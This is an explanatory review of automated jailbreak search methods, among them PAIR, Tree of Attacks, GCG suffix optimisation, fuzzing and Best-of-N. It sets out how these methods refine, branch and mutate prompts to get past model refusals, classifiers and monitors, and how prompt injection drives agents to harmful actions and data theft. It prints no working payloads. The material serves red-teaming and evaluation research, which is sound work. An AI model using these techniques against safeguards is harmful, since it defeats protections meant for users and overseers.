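# How jailbreak prompts are refined, branched and mutated: PAIR, Tree of Attacks and evolutionary search

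## What are jailbreak prompts, and what does it mean for one to descend from another?

A jailbreak prompt is text that gets a language model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people wrote the first widely spread jailbreak prompts by hand and shared them online. Since 2023, researchers have also built programs that find such prompts by changing earlier attempts. Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) has one language model repeatedly rewrite an attempt based on the answers it gets. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) writes several versions of each attempt and discards the weak ones. Fuzzers, which come from software testing, and genetic algorithms, which come from optimisation, keep a stock of prompts and make new ones from it.

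A search starts from a prompt called the seed. When the program makes a new prompt from an existing one, the new prompt is the child and the existing one is its parent. A prompt's lineage is the chain of parents that leads back to the seed.

### Why models refuse, and why refusals fail

A language model first learns from a large body of text, much of it from the internet, including some material that developers don't want it to pass on to users. It is then trained on human preferences and feedback from other models to decline certain kinds of request. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, call what the model learns to avoid "restricted behaviors". This second stage of training does not remove the underlying ability to perform these behaviors, so a jailbreak can still elicit them.

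Refusal also seems to be a matter of degree. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied 11 sets of prompts that a model should decline or had declined by mistake. For each set, they computed the direction in the model's internal activations that separates those prompts from ordinary ones. In the open model Gemma-2-9B, the directions differed considerably (typical cosine similarities were 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical), but pushing the activations along any of them had much the same effect. The harder the push, the more the model refused, even when requests were harmless. Joad and colleagues changed activations rather than prompts, so this does not show how a jailbreak works, but it makes it plausible that a failed prompt can come close to succeeding.

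Models often have other safeguards besides trained refusal. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes using classifiers, which are separate, smaller models that monitor the conversation and block requests or outputs that look dangerous. The post also acknowledges that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic response to a forbidden prompt P by submitting a modified prompt P′. They sort the results into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases. The unclear cases matter because a model can answer P′ without giving anything requested in P, if the rewriting has turned the request into a different and harmless one. This is called drift when it happens gradually over many rewrites, and an automated search that only tries to avoid refusals will produce it.

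Wei and colleagues propose two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to follow instructions as well as to be safe, and a prompt can set these two goals against each other. The second is mismatched generalisation, meaning that safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the original training, so the model can handle some inputs that it never learned to refuse. Attacks built on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts the team tried against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, both long since superseded. The explanation is still a hypothesis, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reasons as insufficiently understood. If mismatched generalisation is even partly right, small changes to a failed prompt are worth trying because some will produce inputs that safety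 training never covered.

### Why developers automate the search

Developers look for jailbreaks in their own models to fix them, a practice called red teaming. People are good at this but slow. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) gives scale as the main advantage of automated methods, but acknowledges that they tend to repeat known attack strategies. Automated attacks can also be used in training. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), human testers cannot supply attacks in the volume and variety needed to train a model to resist them. OpenAI trained GPT-Red to attack other models by sending a prompt, observing the response and trying again. Against GPT-5.1, it found a successful attack in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Those attacks were prompt injections (instructions planted in web pages, files and the like), not jailbreaks, so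 the figures show the appeal of repeatedly testing and revising prompts but are only limited evidence about the methods described here.

Automation also lets researchers measure how well a model is protected. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost to an attacker of reliably jailbreaking each of four leading models. The highest estimate was more than a hundred times the lowest.

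### The search as a formal problem

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, the paper that introduced PAIR, state the task in one line:

> find P such that judge(P, R) = 1, where R ~ q_T(P)

P is a prompt, a sequence of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads). T is the target model, whose refusals are being tested, and q_T(P) is the probability distribution over its possible responses to P. The target generates a response one token at a time, so the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. R is one response drawn from q_T(P). The judge, a model or a classifier, takes P and R as input and returns 1 for a jailbreak and 0 for anything else.

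Because R is drawn at random, the same prompt can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Chao and colleagues set the target's sampling temperature to zero to remove most of this randomness from their experiments.

The line above also leaves out the original request, so P could be a request for something else. Chao and colleagues therefore give each search an objective, which describes the content sought and guides how prompts are written and judged. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023), which introduced TAP, is stricter. Its judge compares the response with the original request, and a separate check tests whether the rewritten prompt still requests the same information.

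A third model, the attacker, searches for jailbreaks by writing new prompts or rewriting old ones. In PAIR and TAP, it also receives the target's answers. A rewrite that uses the target's answer and the judge's score to improve on earlier attempts is called a refinement. The search is black-box, meaning that it uses the target's text inputs and outputs but not its weights. Each prompt sent to the target counts as one query, and calls to the attacker and the judge are additional. Methods are usually measured by their attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which the judge records a jailbreak within the allowed budget. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used the same set-up to apply four families of automated attack to two Anthropic models, over 7,826 harmful requests.

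A judge that returns only 0 or 1 gives every failure the same score, which is a drawback for a search. TAP's judge therefore gives a score from 1 to 10. Mehrotra and colleagues count only a 10 as a jailbreak, but the program uses the lower scores to rank its failures and decide which to build on. Both the jailbreak count and the ranking depend on the judge's accuracy, and error rates vary widely between judges.

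### Changing tokens and changing sentences

The best-known alternative to this kind of search does not write sentences at all. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, leave the user's request as it is and add a suffix, a string of extra tokens, which their program then optimises. The method is called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Its aim is to make the target likely to open its response by agreeing, on the theory that a model which has begun to comply will usually carry on. In symbols, it minimises the loss

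> L(x) = −log p(y | x)

where x is the request with its suffix and y is a fixed, affirmative opening.

In each round, the program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the token at every position in the suffix, which gives a rough estimate of how much each possible replacement would help. It shortlists the most promising replacements at each position and draws a random batch of single-token swaps from the shortlists. It then runs the model on each swap to get the true loss, keeps the best one, and starts the next round from there. Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, so GCG cannot be run directly on a model that is available only through a company's interface. It also takes a lot of computation. Chao and colleagues ran it for 500 rounds with 512 candidates a round, or about 256,000 evaluations for each request.

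GCG also produces a lineage, in a sense. Each suffix differs from its parent by one token, and the program keeps one of 512 children. The way a program chooses which position to change greatly affects its success rate. AutoPrompt, an older method, picks one position before searching for a replacement token, and in tests by Zou and colleagues it succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 88% for GCG.

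Attacks of this sort are called token-level. Their suffixes usually read as gibberish, so a filter that looks for improbable text can catch them. Prompt-level attacks use ordinary language and rely on its meaning to manipulate the model. A language model can write them without access to any model's weights, but then the program has no gradient to indicate which word to change and has to learn from responses and scores instead.

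### Seeds, mutation and selection

The vocabulary for searching without a gradient comes from two older fields. One is fuzzing, which means running a program on strange inputs to see whether it breaks. Manès, Han and colleagues (2018), in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, trace the word to a 1990 paper by Miller and colleagues, whose "fuzz" program produced streams of random characters. Later fuzzers start from a pool of seeds, which are mostly well-formed inputs. They pick a seed, modify it, and run the program on the result, and a component called the bug oracle checks whether the run violated a security policy. Many then update the pool and repeat the process.

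*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) applied this loop to prompts. Its seeds are jailbreak templates that people had posted online, each with a gap for any request. The program selects a template, mutates it (changes this one parent to produce a child), inserts a request and sends the result to the target. If the judge records a jailbreak, the new template joins the pool. Otherwise, the program discards it.

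The judge does the job of the bug oracle, but a jailbreak is harder to identify than a crash because the judge has to read the response and decide whether it counts as one. AFL, the fuzzer on which Yu and colleagues modelled theirs, can also keep an input that caused no crash if it reached a part of the program that no earlier input had reached. A black-box language model gives no such sign of progress, so the nearest substitute is a graded score from the judge.

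The other field is evolutionary computation, which goes back at least to 1960, when Lawrence Fogel used simulated evolution to produce simple prediction machines. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions and scores each one with a fitness function. It picks parents, usually favouring the fitter ones, and produces children by mutation or by crossover, which combines two parents into one child. The children then replace some of the weaker candidates. People who design fitness functions learn to reward partial progress. For example, a scheduler who wants to flatten a peak in workload does better to count how often and for how long the load is too high than to measure the peak alone. The 1-to-10 judge scores partial progress for the same reason.

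### Four attempts, three searches

Suppose a target refuses a request, and four attempts to get an answer, A, B, C and D, score 3, 6, 1 and 5. Only a 10 counts as success, so all four have failed. The table gives one possible next step for each kind of search.

| Search | New prompts | Discarded | Queries | Attacker calls | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain | E, from D | None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
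| Tree with room for two | B1 and B2, from B; D1 and D2, from D | A and C; then D2, unsent | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Breeding population of four | X, from B and D; A1, from A | A and C | 2 | 1 | 2 |

In the chain, A to D are four generations, each after A rewriting the one before. The attacker can see the whole record when it writes E. D is E's parent even though B scored higher, but the attacker can still reuse whatever was promising in B.

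The four prompts are siblings in the tree because they were all written from the original request. The program keeps the two best and has the attacker write two children for each. It then checks the four new prompts before sending any of them, and drops D2 because its goal no longer matches that of the original request. Removing candidates, before or after they reach the target, is called pruning. Here it avoids one query to the target but requires four extra calls to the judge, one for each new prompt.

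Of the three, only the population has prompts with two parents. The program makes X by joining part of B to part of D, which doesn't require the attacker. It makes A1 by having the attacker reword A. B and D stay in the population unchanged. A was chosen by a weighted random draw, in which high-scoring prompts are more likely to be picked but low-scoring ones still can be. A fuzzer that keeps only prompts that fully succeed would have kept none of the four and gone back to its original seeds.

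Suppose that A1 scores 9. The tree could not have found it, because it discarded A immediately. Any search that selects parents by score relies on good prompts tending to have good children, which the formal problem doesn't guarantee. This assumption seems safest when the child is nearly a copy of its parent, as in GCG. A language model told to improve on D may write an E that has no sentence in common with it. E is still D's child, because descent depends on how a prompt was produced, not on how much it resembles its parent.

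### Two kinds of inheritance

Deriving new jailbreak prompts from earlier ones works only if a changed prompt inherits its parent's effect on the same target. Researchers use a separate term, transfer, for when a prompt developed against one model also works unchanged on another. A child prompt may keep all of its parent's effect on one target and still have no effect on a different one.

Yu and colleagues describe a hand-written template that worked on an older version of ChatGPT but did not transfer to an updated version with improved refusals. They added new text at the beginning of the template, and the resulting child worked on both versions.

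## How does PAIR refine a prompt, and does refining beat starting afresh?

When a model refuses a request, a person reads the refusal, guesses what went wrong and rewords the request. PAIR automates this process. Chao and colleagues divide each round into four steps.

1. The attacker writes a prompt P, working from the objective and from a record C of the search so far. In the first round the record is empty.
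2. The program sends P to the target, which gives a response R.
3. The judge reads P and R and returns a score S, 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise.
4. If S is 1, the program returns P and stops. If S is 0, the program adds P, R and S to the record and the attacker begins the next round.

With q_A for the attacker's probability distribution over prompts, one round is

> P ~ q_A(C), R ~ q_T(P), S = judge(P, R), C ← C + (P, R, S)

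The main experiments by Chao and colleagues used Llama Guard, a classifier that labels a response only as safe (0) or unsafe (1). A score of 1 ends the search, so every score the attacker gets back is 0, and anything it learns has to come from the wording of the responses. The attacker's instructions describe a scale from 1 to 10, and two of the other judges they tried can give such scores.

The attacker's standing instructions contain the objective, some worked examples and one of three persuasion strategies: role-playing, logical appeal or authority endorsement. Before writing each new prompt, the attacker must briefly assess how well the last one worked and say what to change. This step comes from chain-of-thought prompting, where a model does better at a task if it first writes out its reasoning.

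The attacker sees the whole record, which it uses to avoid repeating itself and to build on prompts that came closer to working. The target sees only the latest prompt, so a successful prompt has worked as a single message. Someone can then save that prompt and send it again, or try it on another model, without replaying the conversation that produced it. In very long searches, the record becomes too long for the attacker to process, and the program drops the oldest turns.

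### Thirty short chains

PAIR runs N of these searches, called streams, side by side. Each stream keeps its own record, shares nothing with the others and lasts at most K rounds, so a request takes at most N × K queries to the target. The default is 30 streams of up to 3 rounds each, or at most 90 queries, with one attacker call and one judge call per query. The streams diverge because they use different strategies and because the attacker samples at a temperature of 1, which keeps its output varied.

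At the default depth, no lineage is longer than three prompts. PAIR is an iterative refinement method, as it is usually described, but most of its breadth comes from its 30 first attempts.

Chao and colleagues arrived at this shape by running streams up to 12 rounds deep. Jailbreaks were most likely on the first or second query, and further rounds added fewer and fewer. Most successful prompts were therefore either first attempts or had been refined once. Performance fell at depths beyond 50, which the team attributes to the attacker getting stuck in a loop. Extra rounds can't undo a stream's earlier success, so the fall presumably reflects a fixed budget, which allows fewer streams when each one runs deeper.

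The team also varied the attacker and its instructions, always against the open model Vicuna-13B and the 100 requests of a benchmark called JailbreakBench.

| Attacker and instructions | ASR | Mean queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 88% | 10.0 |
| Vicuna | 78% | 20.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69% | 28.6 |
| Mixtral, as reported in the test of instructions | 93% | 13.0 |
| Mixtral, without the worked examples | 76% | 14.0 |
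| Mixtral, without the self-assessment | 87% | 14.7 |

GPT-3.5 did worst of the three, although it is the largest by the paper's count. Chao and colleagues suggest that its safety training may make it a poor attacker, and that an open model lets the program write the start of the attacker's output, which keeps it in the right format.

The two Mixtral rows with full instructions have the same attacker and target but differ by five points. That is a fair indication of how much these rates vary between runs, so the six-point drop without the self-assessment could be chance. The 17-point drop without the examples is harder to attribute to chance. However, the examples shape the first prompt as well as the later ones, so this drop may have as much to do with how a stream starts as with how it is refined.

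Results for the strategies were lopsided. Role-playing on its own found 82 of the 88 jailbreaks, and authority endorsement typically found the fewest.

### Why early success proves little

In all of these ablations, the attacker still saw the target's responses, so the experiments can't show whether reading them helped. The missing baseline is one where the attacker writes a new first attempt after each failure, with no record of earlier attempts, and uses the same total number of queries.

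The concentration of PAIR's successes in the first two rounds doesn't show whether refining beats starting afresh, because repeated first attempts would produce the same pattern. If each attempt had a 30% chance of success regardless of earlier attempts, 30% of searches would succeed on the first try, 21% on the second and about 15% on the third. Differences between requests make the decline steeper, because the easy ones succeed early and leave the hard ones for later rounds.

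In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, PAIR ran eight streams of up to 12 rounds each, and its successes still clustered in the first two rounds. The paper concludes that further iteration helps an attacker little. That is useful advice about long searches, but it doesn't settle whether the second attempt succeeds because the attacker has read the first response. The number of rounds needed also depends on the target. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) found that most of the defences it compared failed within PAIR's first round, while models trained with its own method, INTENT-FT, held out for substantially more rounds.

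A fair test of refining against starting afresh gives both the same number of queries. Ordinary attack success rates (ASR) don't account for this. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that a table can list a 500-step GCG search beside a single rewording as though both had taken the same number of steps. The paper proposes a version of ASR that discounts each success according to the steps it took, but matching the query budgets directly gives a clearer comparison here.

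### Three tries at a hundred requests

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran PAIR in a form that allows the comparison, though for a different purpose. They used a single stream, so parallel streams could not obscure the effect of additional rounds. They ran each of the three strategies for one, two and three rounds on 100 requests from HarmBench, another standard set of harmful requests. The attacker was Llama-3.1-8B, and the targets were two small open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-0.6B.

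Let p be the share of requests that succeed on the first try. If all requests were equally difficult and each try were independent of the others, three first attempts would succeed on a share

> f(p) = 1 − (1 − p)³

Requests vary in difficulty, which can only lower the figure. The curve f flattens as p rises (its second derivative, −6(1 − p), is never positive between 0 and 1), so a request that is easier than average raises the total by less than one that is harder by the same amount lowers it. For example, if one request always succeeds and another never does, the average first-try rate is 50%, and three tries still succeed on 50%. If both had a 50% chance, three tries would succeed on 87.5%. By Jensen's inequality for a concave function, f(p), with p as the average first-try rate, is a ceiling on what independent repetition can achieve.

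The last column of the table gives that ceiling, calculated from the first-try rates.

| Target | Strategy | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | Ceiling for three independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Role-playing | 19% | 42% | 53% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | Logical appeal | 17% | 31% | 55% | 43% |
| Mistral-7B | Authority endorsement | 24% | 47% | 69% | 56% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Role-playing | 28% | 53% | 61% | 63% |
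| Qwen3-0.6B | Logical appeal | 31% | 56% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Authority endorsement | 35% | 61% | 75% | 73% |

On Mistral-7B, refinement beat the ceiling with every strategy. On Qwen3-0.6B it landed within about three points of it, sometimes above and sometimes below.

This reading assumes that the K = 3 column counts every request that succeeded by the third round, not only those that succeeded in it. Maple and colleagues don't state this, but their totals are consistent with it. Across the nine combinations of strategy and depth, 88% of requests succeeded at least once for Mistral-7B and 93% for Qwen3-0.6B. Counting only the three K = 3 runs gives the same totals, so the shallower runs added no further successes, as expected if the K = 3 counts include earlier rounds.

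Sampling error is a bigger worry. With 100 requests, the gap between an observed rate and its ceiling has a standard error of roughly seven percentage points, because the ceiling is calculated from an uncertain first-try rate. None of the three gaps on Mistral-7B (6, 12 and 13 points) is convincing alone. They average about 10 points, with a standard error of about four if the three runs are independent. That is decent evidence that later attempts on this model worked better than fresh first attempts would have.

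The second round looks more useful than the third, at least on Qwen3-0.6B. Two independent tries would be expected to succeed at a rate of at most 1 − (1 − p)², and the K = 2 rates were above that in five of the six cases and level with it in the other. Results for the third round were mixed. With role-playing on Qwen3-0.6B, 25 of the 72 requests left over from the first round succeeded in the second (35%), but only 8 of the remaining 47 did in the third (17%). With authority endorsement on Mistral-7B, the success rate on the remaining requests rose from 24% in the first round to 30% in the second and 42% in the third. Independent repeats would not be expected to produce a rise, because the requests left over get harder.

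Two of the Qwen3-0.6B runs landed below the ceiling, but real resampling would too, by an amount that depends on how much the requests differ in difficulty, so those runs don't show that refinement failed. The first tries of the three strategies give a rough idea of how large that amount is. If some requests were simply hard and others easy, the strategies would tend to succeed on the same ones, and together they would cover fewer requests than if their successes were unrelated. They covered 48% of requests on Mistral-7B, against 49% expected from unrelated successes, and 66% on Qwen3-0.6B, against 68%. The ceiling may therefore be fairly close to what resampling would achieve on these targets, unless each strategy has its own easy and hard requests, which would give the same totals.

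Even the result on Mistral-7B shows only that attempts in a stream are not independent. The attacker may be learning from the target's responses, or it may simply be looking over its own earlier prompts and writing something different each time. Testing an attacker that saw its earlier prompts but not the responses would separate these explanations, but neither Chao and colleagues nor Maple and colleagues did this.

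### Three strategies once, or one strategy three times

An attacker with three queries could also try each of the three strategies once, which reached 48% on Mistral-7B and 66% on Qwen3-0.6B. Refining a single strategy for three rounds reached between 53% and 69% on Mistral-7B, so all three strategies did better than trying each once. On Qwen3-0.6B, refining reached between 61% and 75%, and two of the three strategies did slightly worse than trying each once.

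The upper ends of those ranges overstate the benefit of refinement, because nobody knows beforehand which strategy will do best. Authority endorsement was the best on both of these targets, although it was typically the worst in the original PAIR experiments. Picking a strategy at random would average 59% on Mistral-7B, which is a clear gain over the mixture, and 67% on Qwen3-0.6B, which is practically no gain.

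Maple and colleagues were mainly interested in how much a single headline rate conceals, and they propose two measures of it. Union Coverage is the share of requests that succeed under at least one tested configuration, here the 88% and 93% given above. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) compares the best configuration with the average one:

> VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

The measure is 0 when all configurations do equally well and approaches 1 when only one works. Across the nine configurations, it was 0.425 for Mistral-7B and 0.312 for Qwen3-0.6B. On Mistral-7B, the best configuration scored 69% and the mean was 39.7%.

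VSM and Union Coverage are both worth reporting, but in this experiment they mix the effect of strategy with that of query budget. The nine configurations include runs that stopped after one query, which lower the mean. With the K = 3 runs alone, VSM falls to about 0.14 and 0.11. Union Coverage compares up to nine queries per request with the best configuration's three, and running authority endorsement three times would also have reached some new requests. The gap between 69% and 88% matters to anyone defending a model, since an attacker can try all the variants, but it is weaker evidence that the strategies complement one another.

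The success rate after nine queries also helps to explain why PAIR favours many short streams. On Mistral-7B, one try with each of the three strategies failed on 52% of requests. By the same argument as before, three independent rounds of these tries would fail on at least 0.52³, or 14%, of requests. Nine unrefined queries could therefore have succeeded on at most 86%, while nine refined ones succeeded on 88%. On Qwen3-0.6B, unrefined queries could have reached at most 96%, and refined ones reached 93%. Any advantage refinement had at three queries had mostly disappeared by nine, partly because there was little room left for improvement.

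PAIR's default budget is ten times as large. With 30 first attempts at every request, the third or fourth round of a stream matters only if the request is very resistant. The streams can also run in parallel, whereas the rounds within each one must run in sequence. The default still includes two rounds of refinement, the same depth at which Maple and colleagues saw a benefit. Their results and PAIR's settings are both consistent with refining once or twice and using the rest of the budget on new streams, but neither supports a long chain of refinements.

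### Ten thousand tries with no feedback

Unlike refinement, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) starts from the original request on every attempt and uses the target's response only to check whether the attack has succeeded. Each attempt alters the request at random, for example by changing capital letters or scrambling characters, while leaving it readable. The altered request goes to the target and a judge checks the response. This repeats until an attempt succeeds or N attempts have failed.

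With 10,000 attempts per request, this succeeded on 89% of 159 HarmBench requests against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now superseded. With 100 attempts, it succeeded on 41% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Hughes and colleagues checked the apparent successes by hand, which matters because the judge could wrongly pass any of the 10,000 attempts. However, they also counted incomplete answers as successes if these contained relevant information.

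When the team sent the unaltered request 500 times, so that only the target's own randomness varied the response, the success rate on three leading models was between 3.5 and 22 times lower than with the random changes. They found no significant pattern in which changes worked for which requests, so the variety itself seems to help.

Many of the successful prompts also worked partly by luck. When a text prompt that had worked once was sent again at the same temperature, it produced a harmful response only about 30% of the time. Any search that builds on its best prompt so far therefore risks choosing a poor one, because a single success is weak evidence that a prompt is worth building on.

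The success rate rose smoothly with N, and Hughes and colleagues fitted it with a power law,

> −log(ASR) = a N^(−b)

where a and b are constants for each model. From the first 1,000 attempts they could predict the text success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the power law, though it accepts that the curves look like one. It explains the resemblance by the same spread in difficulty that lowers the ceiling in the three-try test. For one request with success rate p per attempt, the chance of N failures in a row is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially. Averaged over many requests, this chance shrinks far more slowly, because the few hardest requests come to account for nearly all the remaining failures. The average can therefore resemble a power law over a long range of N even if no single request follows one. The paper also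 attributes a reported switch to exponential behaviour at very large N to the limited size of the test sets. Blind repetition on a mixed set of requests thus produces a smooth curve, and a search that uses feedback has to rise faster than that curve to show that the feedback helps.

Refinement can also be combined with repetition, since a better starting prompt makes each later random variation more likely to succeed. Hughes and colleagues adapted PAIR to write a prefix that works across many requests, refining it for up to 30 rounds on four requests at a time. They then applied their random changes to the prefix and request together. The refined prefixes failed in text attacks on Claude models, so they instead put a long series of examples of compliance before the request. On GPT-4o, a prefix raised the final success rate from 86% to 97%. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the number of attempts needed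 to reach a 74% success rate fell from about 6,000 to 274.

### The direct comparison

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the baseline that the PAIR paper lacks. They wanted attacks to test a monitor that screens prompts sent to a Gemini model. Their attacker had up to ten turns per request and could see its earlier attempts, including whether each had got past the monitor and whether it had jailbroken the model. They ran 20 separate searches for each of 100 requests.

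Because they had 20 first turns for every request, they could work out each request's own first-turn success rate and had no need of a ceiling based on the average. If M of the 20 first turns succeeded, then repeating the first turn T times should succeed with probability

> 1 − (1 − M/20)^T

They added this up over all 100 requests and compared it with the adaptive attacker's result in T turns. Repetition did better at every T above 1. If anything, the calculation understated repetition's success, because putting a rate estimated from only 20 searches through a concave formula gives a slightly low answer on average.

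The team then used an automated search to improve the attacker's instructions, which raised the first-turn success rate from 20% to 26%, but repetition still worked better than adaptation. In a further version, the attacker also saw three randomly chosen attempts, successful and failed, from other searches. Adaptation then did better than repetition, but by a margin that Kramár and colleagues call negligible and not worth the added cost. They used single-turn attacks for their main results.

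This is the best-designed test of the question, and its result is at odds with the one on Mistral-7B. The length of the search doesn't explain the difference, because repetition already led after two turns. The strength of the first attempt doesn't explain it either, because the success rate at that point was about 20% in both cases. Drift into harmless questions is also unlikely to have distorted the scores, because under either method a response counted as a success only if it was at least as harmful as the one that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request.

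The systems under attack did differ. In one, a prompt had to get past a monitor as well as the model, and a blocked prompt may give an attacker less to work with than a small open model's refusal does. The attackers and their instructions were different too. With one experiment on each side, we can't tell which of these differences mattered, but the comparison by Kramár and colleagues used 2,000 searches and deserves more weight than a 10-point gap on 100 requests. Refinement can beat fresh attempts, but we can't assume that it will.

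### When the record is worth keeping

*IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of the starting prompt from that of refinement in a related problem, prompt injection, where the attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The attacker never messages the target directly, so the numbers don't carry over to PAIR, but the loop is much the same. A program classifies each failure as a partial success, a detected attack or an ignored one and explains why, and a language model rewrites the planted text accordingly.

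They switched the components on one at a time against the open model Qwen3.5-27B. The harmful-action column gives the share of 120 cases in which the agent did something harmful. The data-theft column gives the share of 128 cases in which the agent both found private information and sent it out.

| Components | Harmful action | Data theft | Mean iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 0% | 6% | 0 |
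| Refinement only | 18% | 11% | 3.94 |
| Seed template only | 24% | 19% | 1 |
| Seed template and refinement | 67% | 34% | 2.45 |
| Both, with the full history | 69% | 60% | 2.69 |

A good seed tried once worked better than nearly four rounds of refinement starting from a bare instruction. Refining a good seed worked far better than either, and Chen and colleagues conclude that refinement works best on a payload that is already good.

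This comparison lacks the same baseline. The seed-only version had one attempt, while the combined version could make several. Four independent attempts, each with a 24% chance of success, could succeed at least once 67% of the time, which matches the combined version's result on harmful actions. The searches that began without a seed averaged 3.94 iterations, so some must have run for at least four. Drawing several seeds at random might therefore have done as well as refining one.

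In the final row, giving the rewriting model its full history barely changed the result for harmful actions but raised it for data theft from 34% to 60%, with hardly any increase in the average number of iterations. Stealing data takes two steps, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the history lets the model keep track of which step had already worked. A fresh attempt would discard that information. A plain refusal from a chatbot provides much less information, which may be why the benefit of refining a jailbreak is hard to establish.

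Newer methods combine refining with starting afresh. In *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a judge scores several aspects of each response, and the method uses the scores to decide whether to refine the prompt, switch to another strategy or go back to the best prompt so far. With ten queries per request, its success rate averaged 89.8% across ten test settings with open models. A single PAIR stream has no mechanism for going back to an earlier prompt, since each round only adds to the record.

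## What do branching and pruning add in Tree of Attacks?

TAP adds branching and pruning to PAIR's loop of attacker, target and judge. The size of the tree depends on the branching factor b (children per prompt), the width w (the most prompts kept after each round) and the depth d (the number of rounds). Mehrotra and colleagues used b = 4, w = 10 and d = 10.

### One round of the search

The tree starts as a root containing the original request and an empty history. The prompts at the ends of its branches are called leaves. Each round has four steps.

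1. The attacker writes b children for every leaf, working from that leaf's history.
2. The judge checks whether each child still asks for the same information as the original request. The program deletes those that don't, before the target sees them.
3. The program sends the remaining children to the target, and the judge scores each response from 1 to 10. A 10 ends the search. Otherwise, the prompt, response and score go into that child's history.
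4. If more than w leaves remain, the program keeps the w with the highest scores, breaking ties arbitrarily, and deletes the rest.

Each leaf keeps only the history of its own branch, so different branches can pursue unrelated approaches. With b = 1 and without steps 2 and 4, Tree of Attacks is a single PAIR stream.

Mehrotra and colleagues designed the tree to fix two faults they saw in PAIR. First, PAIR's parallel streams all start with the same empty conversation history, and many of their first prompts used nearly identical strategies. Second, most of the prompts PAIR's attacker wrote strayed from the request.

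### A ceiling of 340 queries

The first round has one leaf, so it sends at most 4 queries. If all four children survive, the second round sends 16. Only ten of those can go forward, so each of the eight remaining rounds sends at most 40.

> 4 + 16 + 8 × 40 = 340

In general, the maximum is the sum of b × min(bⁱ, w) for i from 0 to d − 1. The simpler bound w × b × d gives 400 because it assumes that the first two rounds also start with w branches. With one attacker call and up to two judge calls per child, a search can also make up to 340 attacker calls and 680 judge calls.

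Actual searches were much shorter. Against GPT-4-Turbo, they averaged 22.5 queries per request, barely more than the first two rounds allow. This is partly because a search ends as soon as it succeeds, and 84% of these did. Early success can't be the whole explanation, though, because TAP averaged only 66.4 queries against Llama-2-7B, where it succeeded on 4% of requests.

Pruning off-topic prompts also keeps the tree small. If six in ten children are off topic, a leaf has 1.6 surviving children on average instead of four, and the tree needs about five rounds to reach its full width. If more than three-quarters are off topic, the average falls below one, and the tree tends to run out of prompts.

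### Removing one part at a time

Mehrotra and colleagues tested the two additions by removing each in turn, with GPT-4-Turbo as the target and 50 harmful requests.

| Version | ASR | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| Without off-topic pruning | 72% | 55.4 |
| Without branching, repeated 40 times | 48% | 33.1 |

Removing the topic check more than doubled the number of queries and appeared to lower the success rate, even though this version tried more prompts. Mehrotra and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to off-topic prompts crowding out on-topic ones. Only ten prompts can advance to the next round, so if more than ten are off-topic, they may fill every place.

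The scoring scale makes it easier for off-topic prompts to crowd out on-topic ones, because the judge gives a 1 both for a refusal and for an irrelevant answer. If 24 of 40 children are off topic and every response scores 1, the ten survivors are selected arbitrarily, and about six of them will be off topic. Tree of Attacks also reports that a prompt was up to 50% more likely to be off topic if its parent was, so keeping such failures in the history did not teach the attacker to avoid them.

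However, the 12-point difference in success amounts to six requests out of 50 and has a standard error of about eight points. The reduction in queries is better supported, but off-topic pruning can't be the only reason for TAP's low query counts. Without the topic check, a failed search should use all 340 queries, and 14 of the 50 searches failed, which would put the mean at 95 or more. The reported mean is 55.4, so something else must also have cut searches short, perhaps attacker output that the program couldn't use.

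The version without branching follows a single chain, which sends far fewer queries than a tree, so the team ran it 40 times per request and counted a success if any run succeeded. Its success rate was still 36 points lower than the full version's, with a standard error of about nine points.

Most of those 40 runs must have been very short. The 26 failed requests averaged at most 64 queries each, or fewer than two per run, although a run could last ten rounds. This is probably because a chain has only one leaf, so a single off-topic rewrite ends the run. If 60% of rewrites are off topic, a chain has a 60% chance of ending in any given round, while a leaf with four children loses all of them only 13% of the time (0.6⁴). A tree can therefore prune off-topic prompts and usually still have siblings to continue from.

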